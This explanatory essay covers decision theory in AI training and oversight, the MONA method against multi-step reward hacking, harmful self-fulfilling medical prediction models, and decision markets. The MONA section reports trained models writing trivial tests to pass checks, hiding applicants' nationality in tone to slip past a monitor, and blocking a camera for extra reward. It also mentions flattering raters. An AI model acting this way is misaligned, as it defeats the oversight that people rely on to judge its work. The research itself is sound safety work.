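The model covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a policy, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Oesterheld leaves open whether the results extend to a sequence of decisions and scores. The theorem also assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and is known to follow CDT or EDT, so it doesn't address which theory a trained agent comes to follow. The model leaves out correlations that don't come from causation, such as those between copies of one program, although Oesterheld expects the results to generalise to them. The proofs use the law of total expectation, so they may not carry over to decision theories that don't maximise an expectation.

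For a firm, the least realistic assumption is that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Suppose that in the earlier example of the loss-making project, the director knows whether times are good but the overseer doesn't. An evidential overseer that judges by the decision alone scores the director using the adviser's old figures, 0.8 for approval and 0.6 for rejection. A director who follows either theory then approves every time. New records wouldn't fix this, because the average after approval would fall towards 0.65, which is still above the old 0.6 for rejection.

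Waiting for the results would solve the problem, because approval would then lower the director's score by 0.1 in good times and bad. If the overseer scores before the results come in, its estimate governs the result, so scoring early helps only if that estimate is good. A causal overseer could also get the right decision without waiting, by scoring approval at 0.65 and rejection at 0.75, but it would need to know how common good times are and what the project does in each state.

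### Approval before results

If designers want the overseer's decision theory to govern the result, Oesterheld recommends having the overseer assign the score before it observes anything new about the world. This makes the score less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer will observe both the action and the world, the designers need to give the overseer and the agent the same decision theory.

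This advice goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly, and doesn't try to bring about a particular state of the world. Oesterheld notes that Christiano considers it crucial for the overseer to look at the action rather than its consequences. Christiano had also stated, without proof, that the overseer's decision theory prevails under this arrangement.

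Approval-direction lets designers postpone hard philosophical questions. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* explains that the approach doesn't commit them to a particular formulation of decision theory. If the overseer changes its mind about Newcomb's problem, its scores change and so do the agent's choices. An agent scored on observed results would keep whatever theory it started with.

### MONA

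In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have since tested a related design, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", for a different purpose, to try to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want. It is especially hard to catch when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus all the rewards it expects later. MONA trains it to maximise only

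r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the current state, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the incentives with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its payoff. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they run only through the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a trick for later, but it can still gain from misleading the overseer in the current step.

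They tested this in three tasks. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded according to how many of those tests the code passed. A second language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. This model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but the MONA model's code did better on a separate set of good tests.

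In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal it through the tone of the text. For a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote a more doubtful summary if she was English than if she was Welsh. Changing only the nationality changed this model's decisions but had little effect on those of the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

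The monitor seems to have mattered little here. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the nationality in its summaries. This suggests that MONA's advantage in this task came mainly from the short horizon.

The last task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. But each box earns a reward of 1, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in both. Each action's approval was the reward expected if a separately trained safe policy, which pushes in one box and stops, took over afterwards. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because the safe policy wouldn't push in a second box. This is a useful conditioning mismatch, since approval is estimated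 as if the safe policy acts next when the agent actually does.

The agent became more likely to block the camera as the researchers lengthened its horizon in this task. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without hacking over a range of horizons. Lindner, one of the researchers, puts this range at roughly five to 15 steps in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025). He also calls random noise a fairly benign kind of error. A real overseer's mistakes may follow a pattern that an agent can exploit.

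None of the three tasks includes a predictor or anything else that would make CDT and EDT recommend different actions, so they test scoring actions before seeing their results, but not Oesterheld's theorem. MONA is also a mixture in Oesterheld's terms, because the overseer can judge early steps by foresight and the last step by its result. In the loan task, for example, the monitor scored the rewritten application before the decision, but the final reward depended on whether the decision matched the correct answer in the data.

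### Foresight against hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results. In the loan task, they passed each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the score of its decision as the approval. Hacking returned, even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time. It learned to write more favourable summaries for some nationalities than for others, and the frozen model used that difference in its decisions.

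The danger depends on how the overseer forms its forecast as well as when. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval. In the safest, the overseer judges whether an action would help it complete the task the way it would have done itself. The least safe runs the whole episode in the real environment, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Between these, an overseer might consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice that a summary contains a hidden clue to nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object to the reason for it.

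Filan generalises this worry. An overseer may approve the first step of a hack if it foresees the high reward but not the trick behind it. It won't approve that step if it can't foresee the reward, or if it foresees both the reward and the trick. Lindner agrees, but thinks an overseer is unlikely to foresee only the reward when people simply think through the consequences of an action. That may be too optimistic for firms, where a director can easily forecast that a reorganisation will raise reported profits without seeing that it will do so by hiding costs.

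By contrast, *RLHS* (2025) argues for scoring by hindsight in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate an AI system's outputs. If people rate an answer by how well they expect it to serve them, the system can raise its score by making them too optimistic. *RLHS* therefore shows evaluators simulated consequences before they rate an answer, and gives a theoretical argument that hindsight generally reduces misalignment and improves utility.

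These two proposals address different problems. An answer that flatters a user is a single-step hack, which MONA can't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues would use other methods for such cases and still keep the overseer from seeing results, because showing them would make multi-step hacks possible again. The argument for hindsight seems stronger when each decision stands alone, but weaker than the argument for foresight when early actions can influence how the overseer later sees the results.

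For Oesterheld's theorem, simulated results also differ from observed ones because a simulation that receives only the agent's action reveals nothing more about the actual world. An overseer that uses such a simulation is still judging by the action alone, so the decision theory built into the simulator governs the result. In Newcomb's problem, a simulator produces evidential scores if it fills the opaque box by sampling earlier games with the same choice, and causal scores if it fills the box before taking the choice into account. Either an evidential or a causal agent would follow whichever scores it got.

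### From ideal approval to learned approval

Scoring an agent by its overseer's foresight can reduce the agent's performance. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against Lee Sedol in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to learn this move, because the overseer wouldn't have recognised its value in advance. They prove that the trained agent scores at least as well as an expert if the approval is the expert's true expected future reward and the optimisation is perfect. But the proof concerns measured reward, and a real overseer has to estimate the expected future reward.

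In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, another the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The comparison figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from the MONA team's released data.

| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
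| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely pushes in even one box has little opportunity to push in two. Heath's runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back.

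Tests in realistic settings are still lacking. Lindner told Filan in 2025 that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, partly because language models were then too hard to train over many steps. He also conceded that, in the programming task, a grader that checked only correctness would have scored trivial tests as highly as thorough ones. He thought MONA avoided trivial tests mainly because the actual grader also rewarded thoroughness, but the team hadn't run the experiment with such a correctness-only grader.

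In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe MONA but report no further tests of it. They present it as an alternative to their team's usual approach of making the overseer better at judging. Most of that effort now goes into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge find flaws in an answer.

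## What does a part trained on past decisions learn to estimate?

A predictor fitted to records learns how things turned out under the decisions people were making at the time, and organisations then often use it to change those decisions. Let x be the known facts of a case, and let the old policy π₀ take action a with probability π₀(a | x). The predictor learns

E₀[U | x] = Σ π₀(a | x) · E[U | a, x]

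where the sum is over the actions. A new policy puts different weights on the actions, so the forecast may be wrong as soon as someone acts on it.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

In the best-known case, which Rich Caruana and colleagues retold in 2015, a 1990s project tried to work out which pneumonia patients hospitals could safely treat at home. One model learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true, but only because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk patients home would have deprived those with asthma of the care that lowered their risk. The researchers noticed the problem because the model's rules were readable. A neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern, and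 perhaps others that nobody could see.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can do harm and still look good when its users check it afterwards. In their main example, a medical centre has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It uses a model to predict survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients radiotherapy helps.

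Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Sixty of those with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months. A common check on such a model is its AUC, which here is the probability that a random survivor had a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 under the new policy because the two groups' survival rates are further apart.

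The opposite can happen too. Suppose that among 200 people who take no medication, a model finds 100 with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors then treat the high-risk group, which halves its risk.

| New policy | Result before | Result after | AUC before | AUC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours | 100 of 200 survive | 80 of 200 survive | 0.60 | 0.71 |
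| Give medication to people at high risk of a heart attack | 40 heart attacks | 25 heart attacks | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A hospital that judged the models by AUC would keep the harmful one and might drop the useful one.

The problem in the radiotherapy example doesn't require a common cause of treatment and survival, since everyone received the treatment. The forecasts of 60% and 40% were correct for treated patients. But the centre needed to know how much difference the treatment made, and it couldn't learn that from records that included only treated patients.

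Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. The old policy treats everyone or no one, and the new one treats only patients whose forecast is above a threshold. The model uses one feature with two values, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, the AUC can't fall after deployment. The new policy does harm if it stops treating a group that benefits from treatment or starts treating a group that treatment hurts. Neither condition depends on how well the model fitted the old records, so even an excellent validation study gives no assurance that using the model will help.

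Calibration is a more informative check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a forecast of 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions in this setting, because it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, only 20% of the patients with a forecast of 40% now survive, which shows that something changed. But the useful heart-attack model also becomes miscalibrated, so the hospital still has to check whether patients are doing better.

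In a 2023 version of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to a random subset of caregivers. This tests the whole procedure, including what doctors do with the forecasts. They also suggest building models that predict the outcome under each treatment.

Retraining on new records can make a harmful policy permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that reserves ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. If the model estimates a lower chance for stem-cell transplant patients, they stop getting ECMO and their survival may worsen. Better machines might have made ECMO worthwhile for them, but no new records would show it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to results that earlier predictions influenced,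 and looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. The second idea needs care, because doctors may have treated those patients after seeing hopeful signs that weren't in the model's data.

### Doing what has worked

When a part makes decisions and learns from the results, its records change along with its behaviour. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that a learner facing a series of similar Newcomb-like problems in effect follows EDT if it chooses the actions that high rewards have followed in the past.

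Suppose a learner tries every action many times and the problem stays the same. By the law of large numbers, the average reward after action a approaches E[R | a], the evidential expectation of a. The learner picks the action with the highest average, so it picks the one with the highest evidential expectation. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the higher average reward, so the learner takes one box, and it doesn't need a theory of why the money was there to do so.

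This makes EDT easy to implement. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that someone can estimate what EDT needs by watching similar agents face the same problem, whereas CDT generally requires data from interventions. But the agents must also have similar knowledge, which was the problem with the adviser's records of other boards.

A learner can sometimes correct this kind of error by experimenting. In the earlier example of the loss-making project, a learner that starts from the old records approves nearly every time. If it also rejects the project at random now and then, the averages in its new records will approach the causal expectations, 0.65 with approval and 0.75 without it. Once the new records outweigh the old ones, the learner rejects the project.

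### When the environment responds to the policy

Random experiments can mislead a learner if its environment responds to its policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give an example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A self-driving car chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving looks good. But if a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can safely cut these cars off.

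They study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward for each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the learner takes one box, but can't foresee the random draw itself. It fills the opaque box with probability p. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5, so the expected rewards are

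- 10p for taking one box
- 10p + 5 for taking both boxes
- p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole.

The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10. But taking both appears to earn 5 more at every value of p, so a learner that keeps trying both actions moves towards taking both and ends up earning 5.

Oesterheld's learner took one box because its predictor tracked each choice, including any random ones. Here, the predictor tracks only the policy, while the learner credits its rewards to single actions. The learner has a conditioning mismatch because it estimates an action's value given its current policy but uses the estimate to change that policy. Bell and colleagues note that learners that assign values to whole policies do converge on the policy with the highest evidential expectation.

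A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy in this problem. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a value-based learner converges on is strongly ratifiable, provided that its estimates become accurate and it eventually takes the action with the highest estimate almost always. If the learner stops trying some actions, the policy need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the actions it takes are equally good. Always taking one box is weakly ratifiable, so a learner that stops trying two-boxing early enough could keep taking one box.

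A strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, but a learner may never reach one. In one version of Death in Damascus, a traveller earns 10 for avoiding Death and nothing otherwise, and Death knows how likely the traveller is to choose each city. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for rare random experiments, so it never gives both cities equal probability and can't converge. It settles on one city, finds Death there, and switches. Even if it spends half its days in each city overall, it earns almost nothing, because Death knows where it will probably be on any particular day.

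A softmax learner does better here. It takes actions with higher estimates more often, but shifts only gradually towards always taking the one with the highest estimate. In an uneven version of the problem, the reward for going to Aleppo is 5 even if Death is there, and the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found this policy in simulations if they shifted slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which learning pushes a softmax learner away from the only ratifiable policy, and proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

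*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a similar effect in an experiment where Kimi K2.6, a language model, played against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced answers that beat the group's average.

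Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer scores (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47, each defecting answer scores 24/15 = 1.6, and the group average is 0.75. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected. The training compares single answers while holding the rest of the group fixed, as the value-based learner compares single actions under its current policy.

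The effect spread beyond the games. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Of its answers to 130 questions about decision theory, 24 moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setup to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

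### Sequence models that learn from their own actions

A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A model trained on recordings of an expert at work can act by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can fail when the expert knew something that the recordings don't show.

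In the simplest example from Ortega and colleagues, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. If the model then picks a box itself, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model uses its own action as evidence about a hidden fact that did not influence that action.

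Self-delusion can also stop a model from learning when choices are repeated. Suppose one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model starts without that information, so it gives each machine a 20% probability of being the best.

Write θ for the best machine, a for the machine the model plays and o for the result. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's choice updates by

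P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is the mistake. It would be correct if the expert had chosen the machine, but the model chose it without knowing θ. Treating the choice as an intervention removes that factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

If the model plays machine 3 and gets nothing, the mistaken formula gives machine 3 a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the other four machines a weight of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Machine 3's probability is then 0.15/0.45, or about 33%.

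| How the model treats its own choice | Probability that machine 3 is best, before playing it | After no payout | After a payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As evidence | 20% | 33% | 82% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 8% | 43% |

The deluded model assigns a higher probability to machine 3 being the best after losing on it. Each play multiplies the odds in favour of that machine over any other by six, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one. A loss divides the odds by only three, so they double with every losing play.

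Ortega and colleagues ran this example several times, for 20 rounds each. In one of the three deluded runs they show, the agent played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. In another, it settled mostly on a different wrong machine. In all three runs that treated choices as interventions, the agent was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

### What the repair requires

Someone who has the formula can easily leave out the mistaken factor, but a neural network trained on recordings has only learned to continue sequences and has no separate term that engineers could delete. Ortega and colleagues propose a different training method called "counterfactual teaching". The model predicts the expert's next action, then takes an action of its own, and the sequence continues from that action. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done at that point.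 Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, not for the action it took. Because the model's own past actions carry no information about the hidden fact, it learns to ignore them as evidence and to use only their results.

The expert has to be available while the model is training. A fixed set of recordings, however large, isn't enough in general, because once the model departs from a recording, it doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, since the hidden fact may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

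The problem is small if the model's observations soon reveal the hidden fact, as when the model can see the prize through the side of the box. It can be worse than in the slot machine example if a model's own text ends up in the data for the next round of training. The new model then learns from the old one's delusions, much as the intensive-care model would learn from deaths that followed its own advice.

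### Asking for a high return

A Decision Transformer is a sequence model trained to predict an action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To get a decision, its users specify a high reward and carry out the action it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that this can fail in random environments even with unlimited data, because a high reward may have come from luck.

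Suppose a safe investment always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. A model is trained on records containing equal numbers of each. Every return of 10 came from the gamble, so the model always gambles when asked for 10, and earns 3 on average instead of 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general error as choosing actions by their best possible results instead of their average results. The model would choose correctly here if asked for 5, but its users would need to know beforehand what the best policy earns.

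*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that imitating successful cases is a cautious improvement if the definition of success matches the real objective. Suppose the only aim is to succeed, one method works 60% of the time and another 40%, and people have used them equally often. The better method then accounts for 60% of the successes, so a model that imitates successes uses it 60% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 52%. The gain is small because imitation still gives a lot of weight to old habits.

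Luck from before the decision can also skew the model's decisions. In the loss-making project example, every company that earned at least 0.9 did so in good times, and 80% of the directors approved the project in good times. A model asked for earnings of at least 0.9, with no information about the times, would approve the project in 80% of cases. Average earnings would be 0.67, compared with 0.70 under the directors' old habits. Asking for high earnings doesn't make the times good, but the model treats the chosen target as if it were an observed result, which Ortega and colleagues regard as another form of self-delusion.

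### Does current training remove these effects?

Language models first learn to predict text by people who often knew things that the text doesn't reveal. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs should reduce self-delusion, because the model chooses without knowing the hidden facts and isn't rewarded for treating its choices as evidence about them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this training helps, but none directly tests Ortega and colleagues' problem.

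Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. As the share of wrong answers increased, models became less accurate at the hundredth turn, even though the measure didn't penalise them for starting from a wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one.

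The dictionary was in full view, so no expert had hidden knowledge in this task. One possible explanation is that the model treats earlier mistakes as evidence that the text comes from someone who makes mistakes, and continues in the same way. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewarded correct answers instead of likely continuations. But these models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers, and removing the history helped other models too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning models have learned to treat their own past actions correctly when they do refer to them.

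*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and, without changing the grid, added a sentence saying that, on another look, its second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its planned final move a probability below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time even if that probability was at least 95%. But a reported second look is reasonable evidence if such reports are usually honest, so the switching is better evidence of how strongly a model relies on its own words than of a delusion.

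A recent training method, on-policy self-distillation, resembles counterfactual teaching. A "student" model writes an answer, and a "teacher", a copy of the student that can see the solution, indicates at each step what it would have written next. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, because the teacher knows more, the student can at best match the average of what the teacher would write across the solutions possible given what the student sees. Ortega and colleagues also want an imitator to learn this average, but it can leave the student more uncertain. In one test, the teacher rescued 77% of the student's failed attempts and the student rescued 37%, so a large part of the teacher's skill came from information the student would never have.

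*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) concludes that a good solver with extra information can be a bad teacher. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that giving the teacher such information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms, but helped models trained only to follow instructions. The review attributes the drop to a teacher that stops hesitating because it already knows the answer. A student that copies this confidence may stop checking its work, which it still needs to do because it doesn't know the answer.

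## Can betting markets on the results of a decision be used to make it?

A board could replace its adviser with a betting market. Prices can combine information that many people hold separately, and traders have a financial reason to use what they know. According to Overcoming Bias' *My Best Idea* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson first proposed markets that advise on particular decisions in April 1996. In a decision market, traders bet on the result of each option, and the exchange refunds bets on options that don't go ahead. In futarchy, Hanson's name for governing this way, voters decide what they want and how to measure it, and the government adopts the option with the highest conditional price.

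### One bet, from payment to refund

Suppose a trader buys a contract from an exchange for 60 cents. The contract pays $1 if a company makes a profit next year, on condition that the board replaces its chief executive.

- If the board keeps the chief executive, the trader gets the 60 cents back.
- If the board replaces the chief executive and the company makes a profit, the trader receives $1 and gains 40 cents.
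- If the board replaces the chief executive and there is no profit, the trader loses 60 cents.

Let r be the probability that the chief executive is replaced, and p the probability of a profit given a replacement. The trader's expected gain is r × (0.40p − 0.60(1 − p)), which simplifies to r × (p − 0.60). This is positive whenever p is above 0.60, however likely the replacement is. Traders therefore buy while the price is below p and sell while it is above, so the price tends towards p. In a second market, the price tends towards the probability of a profit given that the chief executive stays.

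Ordinary prediction markets give this information only by accident. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) describes a day when a scandal raised Maine Democratic candidate Graham Platner's chance of dropping out from 9% to 96%. The Democrats' chance of winning rose from 54% to 63%. If the news affected their chance only by making him more likely to drop out, his dropping out would raise it by 9/0.87, or about 10 percentage points. A decision market would have shown this kind of estimate all along, and the post calls it exactly what a decision maker needs.

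Critics dispute that last step. A candidate caught in a scandal is more likely to stay in the race if the scandal fades, so the price conditional on his staying partly reflects the scandal fading. That price would overstate the Democrats' chances if he stayed whether or not the scandal faded.

### What the price measures

The price p is an evidential expectation, E[U | chosen], so it reflects what the choice is evidence of as well as what the choice causes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015, and Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory (EDT). *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a climate treaty that does nothing. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, its adoption is evidence of rising emissions, and the market will make it look harmful.

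Betting on results that come well after the decision rules out this kind of reverse causation, but not common causes. A new owner who hates the chief executive might dismiss him and then ruin the company out of spite. The dismissal would then be a bad sign for the company even if he were terrible at his job.

Traders who believe in CDT would set the same prices. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, explains that they would still bet on P(X | A), because that is how the market pays. In Newcomb's problem, a market whose choice the predictor forecasts with 90% accuracy would price taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000, so it would take one box. The two expectations differ here even though the market alone makes the decision.

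Hanson has acknowledged the problem since at least 2002, when he called it decision selection bias and connected it with Newcomb's problem in a set of slides, *Conditional Markets*. He claims that it is uncommon and that good design can avoid it.

### Why the payment rule can't repair it

Letting the market make the decision can create a selection effect of its own. Suppose a project goes ahead only if its price ends above 25 cents, and bets are refunded otherwise. The price is now 30 cents, and a trader thinks the project is worth 20. If she is right, other traders will probably come to agree with her, the price will fall below 25 cents, and she will just get her money back. If she is wrong, the project will probably go ahead and she will lose money. She therefore stays out of the market, and the price remains too high.

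It is natural to look for a payment rule that would make her bet her true estimate. A short proof shows that none exists if the exchange always refunds bets after a low price. Let x be what the trader pays, Y the final price, Z the result and c the threshold. The exchange may choose any payment f(x, Y, Z) when Y is at least c, but it returns x when Y is lower. Her expected payment is

P(Y < c) · x + P(Y ≥ c) · E[f(x, Y, Z) | Y ≥ c]

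This expression does not depend on what the project would achieve after a low price. Suppose two traders agree that the price has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, and that the project then succeeds 80% of the time. One thinks the project would succeed 40% of the time if someone carried it out after a low price, and the other thinks it would always fail. Their causal estimates are 60% and 40%, but they expect the same payment and will bid the same amount.

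The traders must agree on the whole joint distribution of Y and Z above the threshold. The proof originally assumed only that they agreed on the average result there. The blogger who wrote it corrected this after a reader noticed that the assumption was too weak, because the payment might also depend on how the results were spread out.

The proof does not rule out randomised designs, in which a project sometimes goes ahead despite a low price. It also leaves open the possibility that a market could pick the right option while pricing it wrongly.

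### Two coins on Manifold

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a 2025 experiment in which the option with the higher price might not be the better choice. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, set up markets on two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Twenty-four hours before the markets closed, traders would learn which side Coin B always landed on. Bailey would then flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 in play money for each contract on it if it landed heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

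Everyone knew that coin A was slightly better before the news, but the price of coin B soon rose to about 90 cents. Another user created derivative markets on both coins to try to correct this, but the gap in the main markets remained.

The high price made sense for traders who expected a refund if coin B turned out to be bad. Let q be the probability that the market switches to coin A after learning that B always lands tails, and assume that it always picks B after learning that B always lands heads. A contract on B then pays $1 with probability 0.59, and the exchange refunds it with probability 0.41q. The price at which a buyer breaks even is

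0.59 / (1 − 0.41q)

A price of 90 cents implies that q is about 84%. Traders prefer coin B, the worse coin, whenever q is above about 4%, which requires very little faith in the market.

| Chance that the market drops a bad coin B (q) | Break-even price of coin B | Chance that the flipped coin lands heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 59 cents | 59% |
| 50% | 74 cents | 71.3% |
| 84% | 90 cents | 79.7% |
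| 100% | $1 | 83.6% |

The last column shows why the distorted price doesn't have to lead to a bad choice. Someone who waits for the news picks B if it always lands heads and A otherwise, and wins with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 83.6%. Choosing A at the start wins only 60% of the time. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes Dynomight acknowledging that, by the close, the prices did reflect what each coin would do. The early price of B would mislead only someone who treated it as the chance of heads if Bailey flipped B that day.

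That mistake would be small with these coins, but it can be large. If coin B had only a 30% chance of always landing heads and q were still 84%, its break-even price would be 73 cents. Anyone who acted on the early prices would choose a coin half as good as the alternative.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* objects that real decisions rarely have known odds or a set time when something about one of the options will be revealed. It compares the coin game to gerrymandering, which is a serious problem for republics but hardly a reason to abandon them. The objection is a fair point about how common the effect is, but boards often learn something between asking for advice and deciding.

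### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. The early price then includes a guess about what the decision will reveal.

A board that knows more than the traders has the same effect. Suppose a company will be worth 8 under a new chief executive, and either 12 or 2, with equal probability, under the current one. Traders don't know which, but they expect the board to know and to keep the current chief executive only if the company will be worth 12. They therefore price the company at 12 if the board keeps the chief executive and at 8 if it doesn't. If the board in fact knows no more than the traders and follows these prices, it makes the wrong choice, because the company would be worth only 7 on average under the current chief executive.

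Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting the market decide directly, or letting people with the board's information trade. It also recommends announcing the exact time of the decision, using prices from a short period just before it, and paying extra for information shortly before that period. Using late prices would fix the problem in the earlier example of the election and the possible nuclear attack. Once traders know whether the hostile ruler has fallen, the chance of an attack is the same whichever candidate wins. It is one half if the ruler survives and zero if he falls.

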